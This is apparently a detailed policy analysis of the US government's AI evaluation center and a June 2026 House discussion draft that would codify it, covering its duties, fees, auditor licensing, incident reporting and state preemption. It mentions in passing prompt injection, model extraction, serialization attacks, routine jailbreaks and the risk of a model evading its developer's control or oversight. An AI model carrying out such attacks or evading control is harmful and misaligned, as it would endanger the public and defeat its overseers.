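If a test finds a problem, the center can tell the developer, which may fix it or decide that it doesn't need to. NIST describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements". The center can also inform the agencies on the task force and publish its results, but it cannot delay a release or require changes. Its results may have more influence when the government is the customer, because the center has an arrangement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to support evaluations of AI that agencies are considering buying.

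### The executive order of 2 June

In spring 2026 the administration became much more interested in testing models before release. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the reason was Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. The government was poorly prepared. IFP reports that the White House hurriedly set up a task force, while the agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

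President Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but pulled out after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). He worried that the text would "get in the way of" American competitiveness (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a similar version, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security".

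The order directs agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers give the government early access to "covered frontier models". Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives it as 30 days before deployment, while PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes vetting for up to a month. The difference matters to a company in a hurry, because vetting for up to a month could end sooner than a fixed 30-day period.

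The order left agencies to work out which models it covers. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* refers to a threshold that has yet to be set and a classified process for benchmarking models. It also warns that participation could become an industry norm even though the law does not require it. That seems plausible, since a company that declined would have to explain its decision to customers, and possibly to the White House. The order also includes faster work on AI for cyber defense and a push to prosecute people who use AI in cyberattacks, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

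NIST, the center's parent agency, shares responsibility for the voluntary early-access system with several more powerful bodies. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists NIST after the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and reports a 60-day deadline. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the system might build on the center's existing evaluations because so much of the government's expertise is there.

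The center was already testing models before release by agreement with five developers, so the order changed less for it than for the other agencies, which gained a part in designing the system. Some of the testing will be classified, and the center's published duties have it leading only unclassified evaluations. It can contribute to classified ones, but an agency such as the NSA is better placed to run them.

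### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In mid-June, less than two weeks after signing an order that relied on voluntary participation, the administration imposed a mandatory restriction. It limited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to US citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to the newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the measure as export controls. The two descriptions are compatible because American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export, even inside the United States. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

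Transformer argues that the center was "only peripherally involved" in these events. By its account, the Commerce Department formally made the decision on Anthropic's models, but the outcome came from a struggle among people with access to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The center seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. But it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the department to work with the company on reopening access.

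Transformer also cites Politico's list of the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos. The list includes Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce for industry and security, but nobody from the center. Kessler's part of the department administers export controls, which explains his inclusion. NIST does not administer them, so the center could not have imposed or lifted these restrictions, however much the White House respected its work.

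Official documents support the claim that the center does serious testing. The GLM-5.2 report contains detailed scores for Mythos Preview, which did better than GLM-5.2 on nearly every capability test and scored 57 percent on the exploit-building benchmark, compared with 21 percent for GLM-5.2. So the government had its own measurements of that earlier Mythos model. NIST's publications do not describe what officials did with the center's results, so the claim that the tests had little influence on the decisions depends on Transformer's interpretation of events and the reporting it cites. The claim is believable, but nobody outside the discussions can know how much a briefing influenced the decisions.

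Transformer reports other evidence that the center had lost standing. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. In May the Commerce Department removed details of the new testing agreements from its website without explanation. In their safety documents for Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, the companies credit Britain's AISI with finding several vulnerabilities but don't credit the American center with any. This comparison is suggestive, but it covers only what the companies chose to publish. The center may have reported problems privately, particularly if they involved classified matters.

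Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, but NIST published the GLM-5.2 report on 17 July and the Kimi K3 assessment six days later. Any general ban was therefore short. Both reports were about Chinese models, so it may be that officials objected only to reports on American ones. Before the renaming, the institute had published a joint pre-deployment evaluation with its British counterpart, so there was a precedent for publishing results that depended on a developer's cooperation.

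"Peripheral" fairly describes the center's part in the June decisions, but Transformer's other word, "sidelined", goes too far for the office as a whole. The center was testing unreleased models, working with the British and about to publish again. The White House was also still working on voluntary standards for models, and Transformer cites a report that the center would have a "crucial" role in them.

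Transformer sees a statute as part of the remedy, because nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to the center. The stability of a statute might also help the center recruit. But a law that kept the center's present duties would probably not have changed what happened in June. Officials could still have disregarded its results, and the White House could still have replaced its director unless Congress had protected the post.

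### September to December 2026

At the end of September, Trump announced another voluntary arrangement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. The companies promised internal controls to keep their models behaving as intended and outside auditors to check that the controls work. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the agreement mentions no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings to themselves. Trump also promised a board to oversee AI safety but did not say who would sit on it.

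An auditor whom the company picks and pays has a reason to go easy on it. The center would be a natural choice to check the auditors' work, since it already has the tests and doesn't share that incentive, though in TechSpot's account it has no part in the arrangement.

On the same occasion, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official language. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. As a result of the order, by late November the center's NIST page used the name *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The executive branch had renamed the center twice in about a year and a half without needing Congress. The bills introduced in June and July predate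 the new name.

The duties on that page are much the same as those Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The center's recent publications include practices for handling incidents that occur while developers are training or testing a model. In early December it was also seeking comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Measuring uplift helps evaluators judge how dangerous a model's weapons advice is, because even alarming answers provide very little uplift if anyone could find the same information in a library. The comment period closes on 22 February 2027, after the end of the Congress that was considering the center's statute.

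## The June 2026 draft: what it says about the center

Two other bills to codify the center preceded Obernolte's draft. Senator Todd Young introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3952, on 26 February. Maria Cantwell, his partner on the 2024 version, joined him, along with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. On 27 April, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act*, H.R. 8516, with Obernolte as cosponsor. Most of the June draft's language on the center comes from these two bills.

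### The Senate and House bills

Young had offered in 2024 to "call it something else", and his new bill uses the Trump administration's name with "AI" spelled out. The bill would give NIST's director 90 days to set up a "Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation" inside NIST. The center's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems, and the bill lists 17 functions. The center would gain no enforcement powers. Companies would decide which of their material was confidential, and only the center could then see that material, although NIST could publish aggregated data that identified nobody.

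The Senate bill sets no end date for the center, making it the most permanent of the three proposals on paper, but it authorizes no money. Young could expect some support from the right. *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation in Federal Government*, the free-market R Street Institute's comment on the earlier version of the bill, had welcomed the formal establishment of the old AI Safety Institute.

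Lieu's bill is much broader. It also deals with AI education, deepfakes and federal purchasing, and the Speaker referred it to seven committees. Its section on the center is largely Obernolte's 2024 bill with a new name and new dates, and it keeps "safety" among the center's purposes.

| | Senate bill (S. 3952) | Lieu's bill (H.R. 8516) | June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets up the center | Director of NIST | Director of NIST | Secretary of Commerce |
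| Deadline | 90 days | None | 60 days |
| Work | 17 functions | 5 activities the center "may" carry out | 27 duties the director "shall" carry out |
| Authorized money for the center | None | $10 million, fiscal 2027 only | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
| NIST's special hires | Up to 30, until the end of 2035 | Up to 15, until August 2029 | No cap and no end date |
| End of the center's section | None | After six years | After three years |

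### What the draft took from them

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June, lists 27 duties, 18 of which come from Young's bill almost word for word. The draft splits one of his 17 functions in two, merges two others, and turns his mission statement into a duty. In places it keeps his wording where the grammar no longer fits. Young's items begin with words like "Developing" and "Supporting" because his list follows the word "include", but in the draft they follow "The Director shall carry out the following".

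The draft's framework is closer to Lieu's bill. Both would put the center in a new section 5304 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and require a yearly report to Congress within 90 days of the president's budget. Both would also bar governments from using information a company gave the center to regulate that company. Obernolte had already proposed that ban in his own 2024 bill.

The draft omits the consortium of companies and researchers that both earlier bills would have set up to support the center. It also omits the clauses denying the center any new enforcement authority. Those clauses would conflict with the center's role under the draft, which includes licensing and disciplining private auditors.

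### The office and its director

Section 102 of the draft would give the secretary of commerce 60 days after enactment to establish the center, in consultation with the White House science office and the secretaries of energy, defense and homeland security. It does not mention that a center with this name already exists and has no clause on what would happen to the existing staff or to the testing agreements with developers. The secretary would presumably designate the existing office as the center and continue its work.

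Unlike the Senate bill, the section also does not require the center to be part of NIST. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Trahan's office, places it "within the Department of Commerce", so a secretary could leave it in NIST or move it elsewhere in the department. Moving it might make sense if it were going to license auditors, which is unlike anything else NIST does, but would separate it from the laboratories it works with.

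The secretary would then have three months to appoint a director. The draft sets no qualifications or fixed term for the post, and it doesn't require Senate confirmation or protect the director from dismissal. The White House could still remove a director within days, as it did with Collin Burns in April.

The center's stated purposes are to maintain American leadership in AI research and evaluation, speed up the secure adoption of AI, improve the security of American technology, measure and reduce national security risks, and help companies share information with the government. The list again omits "safety," although the word appears later in a duty to advise the president and the secretary.

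### The 27 duties

The word "shall" makes the draft stricter than Lieu's bill. A director who stopped evaluating American models altogether would break the law. But the draft does not require a specific number of evaluations, so a director with little interest in them could probably comply by doing very few.

Several duties concern evaluation. The director would have to assess AI systems developed in the United States and abroad, study the risks of advanced ones, catalog the metrics that companies and universities use, and test whether those metrics work. The director would also have to produce resources that other agencies can use for their own evaluations, which is the draft's version of Obernolte's "regulatory toolbox". In its comparison of the 2024 bills, the Future of Life Institute (2024) argued that the center must be able to test models itself, not just write testing standards, because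 companies are unlikely to be able to do all of that testing in-house. The draft meets that demand, but section 102 does not oblige any developer to hand over a model, so the center's access to unreleased models would still depend on voluntary agreements.

The center would also write voluntary security standards against seven kinds of attack, including prompt injection (the technique behind agent hijacking), model extraction (copying a model by questioning it repeatedly), and serialization attacks (hiding malicious code in the file that stores a model). The substitute for H.R. 9363 that the House Science Committee (2026) considered later in June begins its list of duties with the same seven attacks. The June draft would also have the center study weak points in the chip supply, ways to keep AI from helping people build weapons, and how to recover from cyberattacks that involve AI.

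The center's duties concerning foreign competitors would turn much of Lutnick's 2025 assignment into law. He told the center to look for "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The draft would have the center look for "malign foreign activities" that result from adopting a foreign competitor's AI, track how widely other countries adopt such systems, and compare their progress with America's. The evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi would fit easily under these duties.

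The center would support NIST's Information Technology Laboratory in international standards work and develop guidelines on subjects including data center security and the quality of biological training data. It would also work on detecting and labeling AI-generated content, a task that Lutnick had dropped and the draft restores from the Senate bill. All these standards would be voluntary.

Licensing auditors is the only duty that would give the center power over private organizations. These auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would carry out the legally required checks on whether frontier developers comply with the draft's rules and manage catastrophic risks adequately. The center would set the auditors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review their reports, refer problems to the attorney general, and suspend or revoke licenses. This is a bigger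 change than the other 26 duties combined, because the center has only ever asked for cooperation.

A few of the center's duties look out of place. For instance, it would list high-priority occupations for AI training and examine how the government might use AI against fraud. Both duties come from the Senate bill. They don't require the center's ability to test models, and they would take up staff time at a small office.

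### A seat in White House policy

The draft would require the White House to include the center's director in "any interagency process" it convenes on AI policy. The director could also send assessments and recommendations to the National Security Council and the White House science office without going through the secretary of commerce. Neither earlier bill contains similar provisions.

The center had little part in the White House's first response to Claude Mythos, and the clause addresses that weakness. Under the draft, the director would at least have a legal claim to be included once the White House had started a formal process.

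It would do less about a case like the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, because a president can always consult a few advisers informally. The secretary could also still fire the director, so using the right to bypass the secretary would take some courage.

### Money and fees

The draft authorizes $100 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029, ten times what the center received in 2026. It only authorizes the money, although Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that it would "appropriate" it. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who backed the draft, said in the statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that he was already seeking more money for the center through the 2027 appropriations process.

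The sum has to cover the draft's transparency and audit rules as well as the center's other work. IFP had estimated the cost of the center's existing assignments at $84 million a year. If that estimate is about right, only roughly $16 million would be left for licensing auditors, handling incident reports and everything else the draft adds.

The director could make up the difference by charging fees to licensed auditors and large frontier developers, roughly the biggest companies that train the most advanced models. The fees could not exceed the amount needed to recover the center's costs. The money would go into a separate Treasury account, and the center could spend it without an appropriation from Congress. This is the only income in the draft that would not depend on the annual budget.

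The fee clause is broad. It covers the cost of carrying out the transparency and audit sections as well as "this section", which contains all 27 duties. Read literally, it would let the center bill OpenAI or Google for evaluating DeepSeek. The companies would probably object, and they could do so during the public rulemaking that the director would have to use to set the fees. The rulemaking would also delay the first payments, probably by a year or more.

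An office that depends on fees from the companies it oversees may become reluctant to upset them. The draft limits this risk a little, since the companies could not negotiate their fees individually or withhold them after a bad report. The risk would grow if Congress appropriated much less than $100 million and the center came to rely on the fees.

### Hiring

The center would also get its own authority to hire scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal federal rules. It could pay them up to the vice president's salary, which the Office of Personnel Management's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026) lists as $292,300. The same notice sets the maximum basic pay for senior scientific staff at $228,000, so the ceiling would rise by 28 percent. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than either figure. The higher ceiling would help most in recruiting people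 who already want to work in government but can't afford the pay cut.

This power is modeled on one that NIST already has. The U.S. Code's *Hiring critical technical experts* lets NIST appoint up to 15 people this way, and the authority expires in August 2027. The draft would remove the cap and the expiry date for NIST as a whole, and it sets no cap for the center. Like every other proposal since 2024, the draft does not guarantee a minimum staff.

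The change to NIST's hiring power is outside the new section 5304, so the center's three-year sunset would not apply to it. If Congress passed the draft and did nothing more, the center's statute would expire but NIST would keep its unlimited hiring power, which is the closest thing to a permanent gain in section 102.

### The three-year limit

The center's section "shall terminate" three years after enactment. The sections on transparency and audits end on the same day. Suppose the president had signed the draft into law on 31 December 2026:

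| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Deadline for establishing the center |
| 1 June 2027 | Latest date for appointing a director, if the secretary used all the time allowed |
| 29 June 2027 | Deadline for the center to start accepting reports of safety incidents |
| 31 December 2027 | Deadline for large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors |
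| 30 September 2029 | Last day of the last fiscal year with authorized money |
| 31 December 2029 | The center's section and the transparency and audit sections end |

On this schedule, the center might have a director under the new law for only 31 of the 36 months. The director could have as little as seven months to write the rules for auditors and license the first auditors before developers had to hire one. After that, the audit system would run for two years.

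Obernolte complained in January that every new administration starts over with a new agency. The draft would protect the center when a new president takes office on 20 January 2029, but the statute would expire about eleven months later unless Congress renewed it.

The center could stay open after the law expires. The Commerce Department has run it without a statute since 2023 and could do so again, and Congress could still appropriate money for it. Everything the law had added would end, including the fees, the center's special pay, the seat in White House policy processes and the power to license auditors. A commerce secretary could once again close the center or rewrite its mission in a press release.

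The draft has no instructions for winding down the center's work. It lets the center keep unspent fees indefinitely, but spend them only on duties that would no longer exist. Companies that had shared information in confidence would lose the section's ban on using it to regulate them, although other laws would still protect their trade secrets. A cautious company might hesitate to share much in the final year.

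So the word "permanent", which MeriTalk used in its January report on Obernolte's plan, does not describe this draft. The sponsors' summary could also mislead readers, because it mentions the three-year limit on the draft's displacement of state AI laws but not the limit on the center. The libertarian Cato Institute was clearer, listing the center among the provisions that would end after three years. It also pointed out that the bill would build substantial new governance systems and then unwind them after a relatively short period.

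In a joint op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), Obernolte and Trahan wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". Yet under the draft the center would expire after three years, half the term in Lieu's bill, which Obernolte had cosponsored five weeks earlier. The most likely explanation is the deal on state laws. The center, the federal rules and the limits on the states would all expire together, so members who cared about any of them would have a reason to negotiate a renewal of the whole package. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, gave a related reason when its sponsors released it, saying it "ensures Congress remains engaged" as the technology changes.

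A deadline may well force Congress to return to the subject. It could also make the center a bargaining chip in the next fight over state laws, even if hardly anyone objected to the center itself.

### Confidential information and enforcement

Subsection (d) of the center's section protects information that a company gives the center "pursuant to subsection (c)", the list of duties. The center could not publish the information without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the activity it describes. This protection made sense in Lieu's bill, because that center would have no regulatory role. But the draft's list of duties also includes receiving audit results and referring problems to the attorney general for enforcement.

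The two provisions could conflict. The draft requires a large frontier developer to send the center its own report after each audit, and a company that leaves out something important could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the company could argue that it gave the center the report under one of the duties in subsection (c), so no government may use the report against it.

The government would have good answers. The audit section requires the company to file that report, and a court could decide that subsection (d) covers only what companies share voluntarily. Courts also try to avoid readings that would make another part of the same law pointless. And because the auditor writes the report, the ban would not obviously protect the developer described in it. It might protect the auditor instead, which would conflict with the center's role in disciplining auditors for bad work.

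The government would probably win such a case. But the lawsuit can take years, and the audit rules would be in force for only about two years. Adding one sentence that excludes the transparency and audit sections would remove the problem.

The ban would work as written for information that companies share voluntarily. Like the 2024 version, it has no exception for emergencies. If the draft had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that the Commerce Department could not base its restrictions on anything the company had shown the center.

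### Cross-references that do not match

The draft contains several drafting errors, mostly signs that someone rearranged the text without updating the references:

- The consultation clause tells the director to consult the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others about the evaluations in paragraph (1)(C). The evaluations are in (1)(B), and (1)(C) is about supporting NIST's work on international standards.
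- The yearly report has to cover "strategic bottlenecks" identified under (c)(1)(G), but that paragraph is about testing AI systems with allies. None of the 27 duties mentions bottlenecks.
- One duty calls for standards on "competitive robustness". The drafters almost certainly meant "adversarial robustness", a model's ability to withstand attacks, which the draft defines.
- The audit section describes the center's statute as "added by section 111", when section 102 adds it.

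A court would probably correct most of these if it had to, and the sponsors can fix them before they introduce a bill. They published the text for comment, and its first page still has a blank where the bill's purpose should go.

The confusion over foreign countries is more serious. The draft defines "foreign adversary" using a list in defense law that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the duties refer instead to a "foreign competitor", which the draft does not define. Young's bill used "foreign adversaries" in the duty on data poisoning, so someone seems to have changed the wording without removing the old definition.

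The choice of term affects whom the center would have to investigate. With "adversary", its foreign work would mostly concern China. "Competitor" could also include a French or Canadian developer, and the center would then have to look for malign activities resulting from the use of an ally's models while coordinating its standards work with that ally.

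## The June 2026 draft: audits, state laws and the reaction

The center's section takes up about 19 of the draft's 269 pages, and hardly anyone objected to it. The controversy was over the next 47 pages, which contain duties for AI companies and a ban on some state laws. Obernolte wanted preemption and federal rules in one bill, and he needed Democratic votes. A Democrat was unlikely to give up state safety laws without getting federal ones, and those federal rules needed an agency to run them. This is probably why the plan to write the center, which sets voluntary standards, into law came to include million-dollar penalties.

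The draft is so long because it also includes several bipartisan bills on other subjects, as McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out. The sponsors' section-by-section summary describes three further titles. The workforce title would require employers to state in mass-layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor and to estimate the share of lost jobs it caused. It would also fund AI education and have the Labor Department publish forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. The cybersecurity title would extend to 2035 a law that lets companies share information about threats without antitrust liability. It would also require the largest AI developers to give access to their models to people who maintain critical open-source software. The research title would set up testbeds, write the National AI Research Resource into law and organize international coalitions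 on AI standards.

### Who the rules would cover

Sections 111 and 112 of the discussion draft would apply to developers of frontier models, which the draft defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later modifications. Most companies that only use AI would have no duties under these sections. A developer's duties would depend on the gross revenue it and its affiliates earned in the previous calendar year.

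| Duty | $50 million or less | Over $50 million, up to $500 million | Over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a risk framework | No | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire a licensed auditor | No | No | Yes |

The revenue test exempts small companies from the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded startup could spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model before it had sold anything, and it would not have to file a report with the government.

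The rules are about catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come about in one of these ways:

- The model gives help that isn't publicly available to someone developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
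- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. The part on cyberattacks is surprisingly narrow. If a criminal gang used a model to attack a power grid and directed each step, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition, however much damage it did, because it would have human oversight.

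### Risk frameworks and release reports

Within a year of enactment, each large frontier developer would have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risk, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. It would also have to cover the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

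The company chooses its own risk thresholds, so the law would require less of a company that promises less. If a company promises to withhold any model that could help a novice make a pathogen, releasing such a model would break federal law. The company could also loosen its framework and publish the change up to 30 days later, with a justification.

The Commerce Department could limit this freedom, because the draft lets the secretary issue regulations on the "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" that companies use. The secretary could use this power to set minimum safety standards, or choose not to use it at all.

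A frontier developer would also have to publish a report whenever it released a new or substantially modified model, covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. The report could come out on the same day as the model. The developer would not need anyone's approval. It could redact trade secrets and material that might endanger security if it explained the redactions and kept the full information for five years. Knowingly giving a false impression of the risks in the report would be a violation.

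### Incident reports and a worked example

Under the draft, a "critical safety incident" occurs when someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, when the model's safeguards fail, or when somebody loses control of the model. The draft sets no minimum severity for a failed safeguard. Users often get around models' refusals, so a cautious company might report every successful jailbreak it found, while another might report almost none.

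A developer would have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the center. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a law enforcement agency. The sponsors' summary says the 24-hour report goes to the center, but the bill's text doesn't. The text also makes the 15-day rule apply "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule. On one reading, which the sponsors presumably didn't intend, developers would have to report the most dangerous incidents only to law enforcement, not to the center.

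If the draft became law on 31 December 2026, and a developer with $600 million in revenue discovered on 1 March 2028 that someone had copied the weights of its frontier model, the developer's report would be due by 16 March. A report filed on 15 April would be 30 days late.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts separately. The company could therefore owe up to $30 million for 30 days, or 5 percent of its annual revenue. The center could not impose the penalty itself. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in to the system, would have to sue, and a court could award far less because the draft sets no minimum.

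If the theft had also put lives at imminent risk, the company would have had to alert law enforcement by 2 March. Waiting until 15 April would have made it 44 days late, and the maximum penalty would have been $44 million.

The ceiling is the same for every company. The maximum penalty of $30 million for the original delay would be half the revenue of a developer that makes $60 million, but only 0.1% of the revenue of one that makes $30 billion. The penalties would therefore deter small developers much more than the large ones that the draft is mainly about.

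### How the audits would work

Large frontier developers would have one year to hire an IVO, an auditor licensed by the center. To get a license, an auditor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The center would have to revoke the license if the auditor seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence, fell behind the technology, or had verified models that turned out to be inadequately safeguarded.

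An ordinary audit would go like this:

1. The developer gives the auditor access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. It can set narrow security rules, but the auditor has to disclose any important limits on what it could examine.
2. The auditor reports to the center on whether the developer has obeyed the law and its own framework, and whether its precautions are adequate for each kind of catastrophic risk. It also recommends corrections.
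3. Within 30 days, the developer sends the center its own report, saying what it intends to do. The auditor adds a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within another 14 days, the developer tells the auditor what it has actually done.

The draft calls for audits every six months, although one clause seems to assume they are annual. The center could order extra ones, for example after a serious incident. An auditor would have seven days to tell the center if it learned between audits that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, perhaps because a model had shown a new ability. It would also have seven days to alert the attorney general if a developer's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That is a long time for an imminent risk, given that a developer must report a life-threatening incident within 24 hours.

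The hardest part of the auditor's job would be deciding whether a model's risks have been mitigated enough. The draft defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. An auditor might therefore have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic. There are no agreed rules for this comparison like those financial auditors use to value a company's assets, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

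That is more worrying because the developer chooses the auditor. Few companies both train frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year, so an auditor that lost one client might lose a large part of its income. The center's rules on conflicts of interest and its power to revoke licenses are meant to counter the pressure to please clients. How well they worked would depend on whether the center had enough people to check the auditors' work.

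The draft also does not clearly require a company to pass its audit. The penalties in section 112 apply to a developer that fails to hire an auditor, denies it access, doesn't file its own report, fails to keep records or misrepresents something important, but not to one that rejects the auditor's recommendations. A developer could be told that its safeguards were inadequate, report truthfully that it planned to do nothing, and release its model.

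The draft gives neither the auditor nor the center direct power to stop a release. A company might still violate section 111 if the release broke its own framework, and the center could also try to require corrections through regulations. But the draft mostly relies on making companies describe their precautions and letting others judge them.

The auditors would have broad immunity. If a catastrophe involved a model they had audited, victims could sue them only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few auditors would accept the work, because one lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt them. But the draft removes nearly all financial liability for a bad audit, so the main deterrent to careless work would be the threat of losing a license. The drafters borrowed the standard from a law on emergency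 medical products, and the text still mentions a "covered countermeasure administered to" the victim.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Section 113 would bar employers from punishing workers who report a violation of federal law related to AI. It would protect current and former employees and contractors at any company, not just frontier developers. They could report to a regulator, the police, Congress or a manager with authority to deal with the problem, and would need only a reasonable belief that someone had broken the law.

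A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay, and compensation that covers legal fees. An employer could not use a contract to make workers give up these rights or take complaints to private arbitration.

The section's weakness is that many dangerous things are legal, so an engineer who believed that a model was unsafe, but not that anyone had violated a federal law, might have no protection. The Cato Institute considers the section's narrower focus an advantage over similar state proposals, because disgruntled employees would find it harder to avoid being fired by making an accusation.

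Unlike the sections on transparency and audits, section 113 has no end date. After three years, it would still protect people who reported AI-related fraud, for example, but the draft's own safety rules would no longer be in force.

### Which state laws would go

Section 121 would bar state and local governments from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what happens before deployment: choosing training goals, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens "upon or after" deployment, including how companies offer and use AI products. They would also keep their general laws and their common law, the judge-made rules that let injured people sue for damages.

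The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists some of the laws affected, and opponents of the draft have named others. The last column below compares those accounts with the draft's text.

| State law | Subject | Likely effect of section 121 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Safety and transparency of frontier models | Rules on development displaced; duties that begin at release might survive |
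| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Displaced, according to the sponsors, though the text leaves room for argument |
| California SB 942 | Marking AI-generated images, audio and video | Partly displaced, according to the sponsors |
| New York's law on AI in advertising | Disclosure | Not displaced |
| California laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography | Use of AI products | Not displaced where they regulate use |
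| Self-driving laws in Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas and Kentucky | Safety conditions for operating a vehicle | Probably not displaced |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, California AB 1836, Arkansas HB 1071 | Unauthorized AI replicas | Probably not displaced where they regulate use or distribution |
| Civil rights, privacy, copyright and workplace laws | General rules for everyone | Not displaced |

Press accounts conflict over whether the draft would override state frontier safety laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that it would not override Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in May. Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" that law, along with the California and New York laws, by turning their main requirements into national ones. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)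 observes that the bill makes no distinction between federalization and preemption. The section's heading mentions federalization, but its operative sentence stops states from enforcing their laws, so a state couldn't have a stricter framework than the federal one.

The sponsors' clearest example, AB 2013, is also open to argument. Trahan's office objects that this law applies to startups and open-source developers as well as large companies. The training data summary it requires does describe a model's development, but California could answer that the law regulates what companies tell the public about products they offer, which section 121 leaves to the states. A court might also strike down the law even if Congress does nothing. Lawfare reports that it remained in effect while xAI appealed in a First Amendment case against it, and that the trial judge thought xAI might eventually win.

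The text also leaves two gaps that the sponsors could easily fix. Section 121 does not delay its ban on state laws, so the ban would take effect when the president signed the bill. Large developers would then have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. For much of that year, states could not enforce their own rules on companies' development work, and the main federal rules would not yet apply.

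The other gap, which would last the full three years, is that the federal duties cover a handful of frontier developers while the ban protects developers of any AI model. A state could not write special rules for training a small biology model, even though the draft sets no federal safety rules for its developer.

### The fight over state authority

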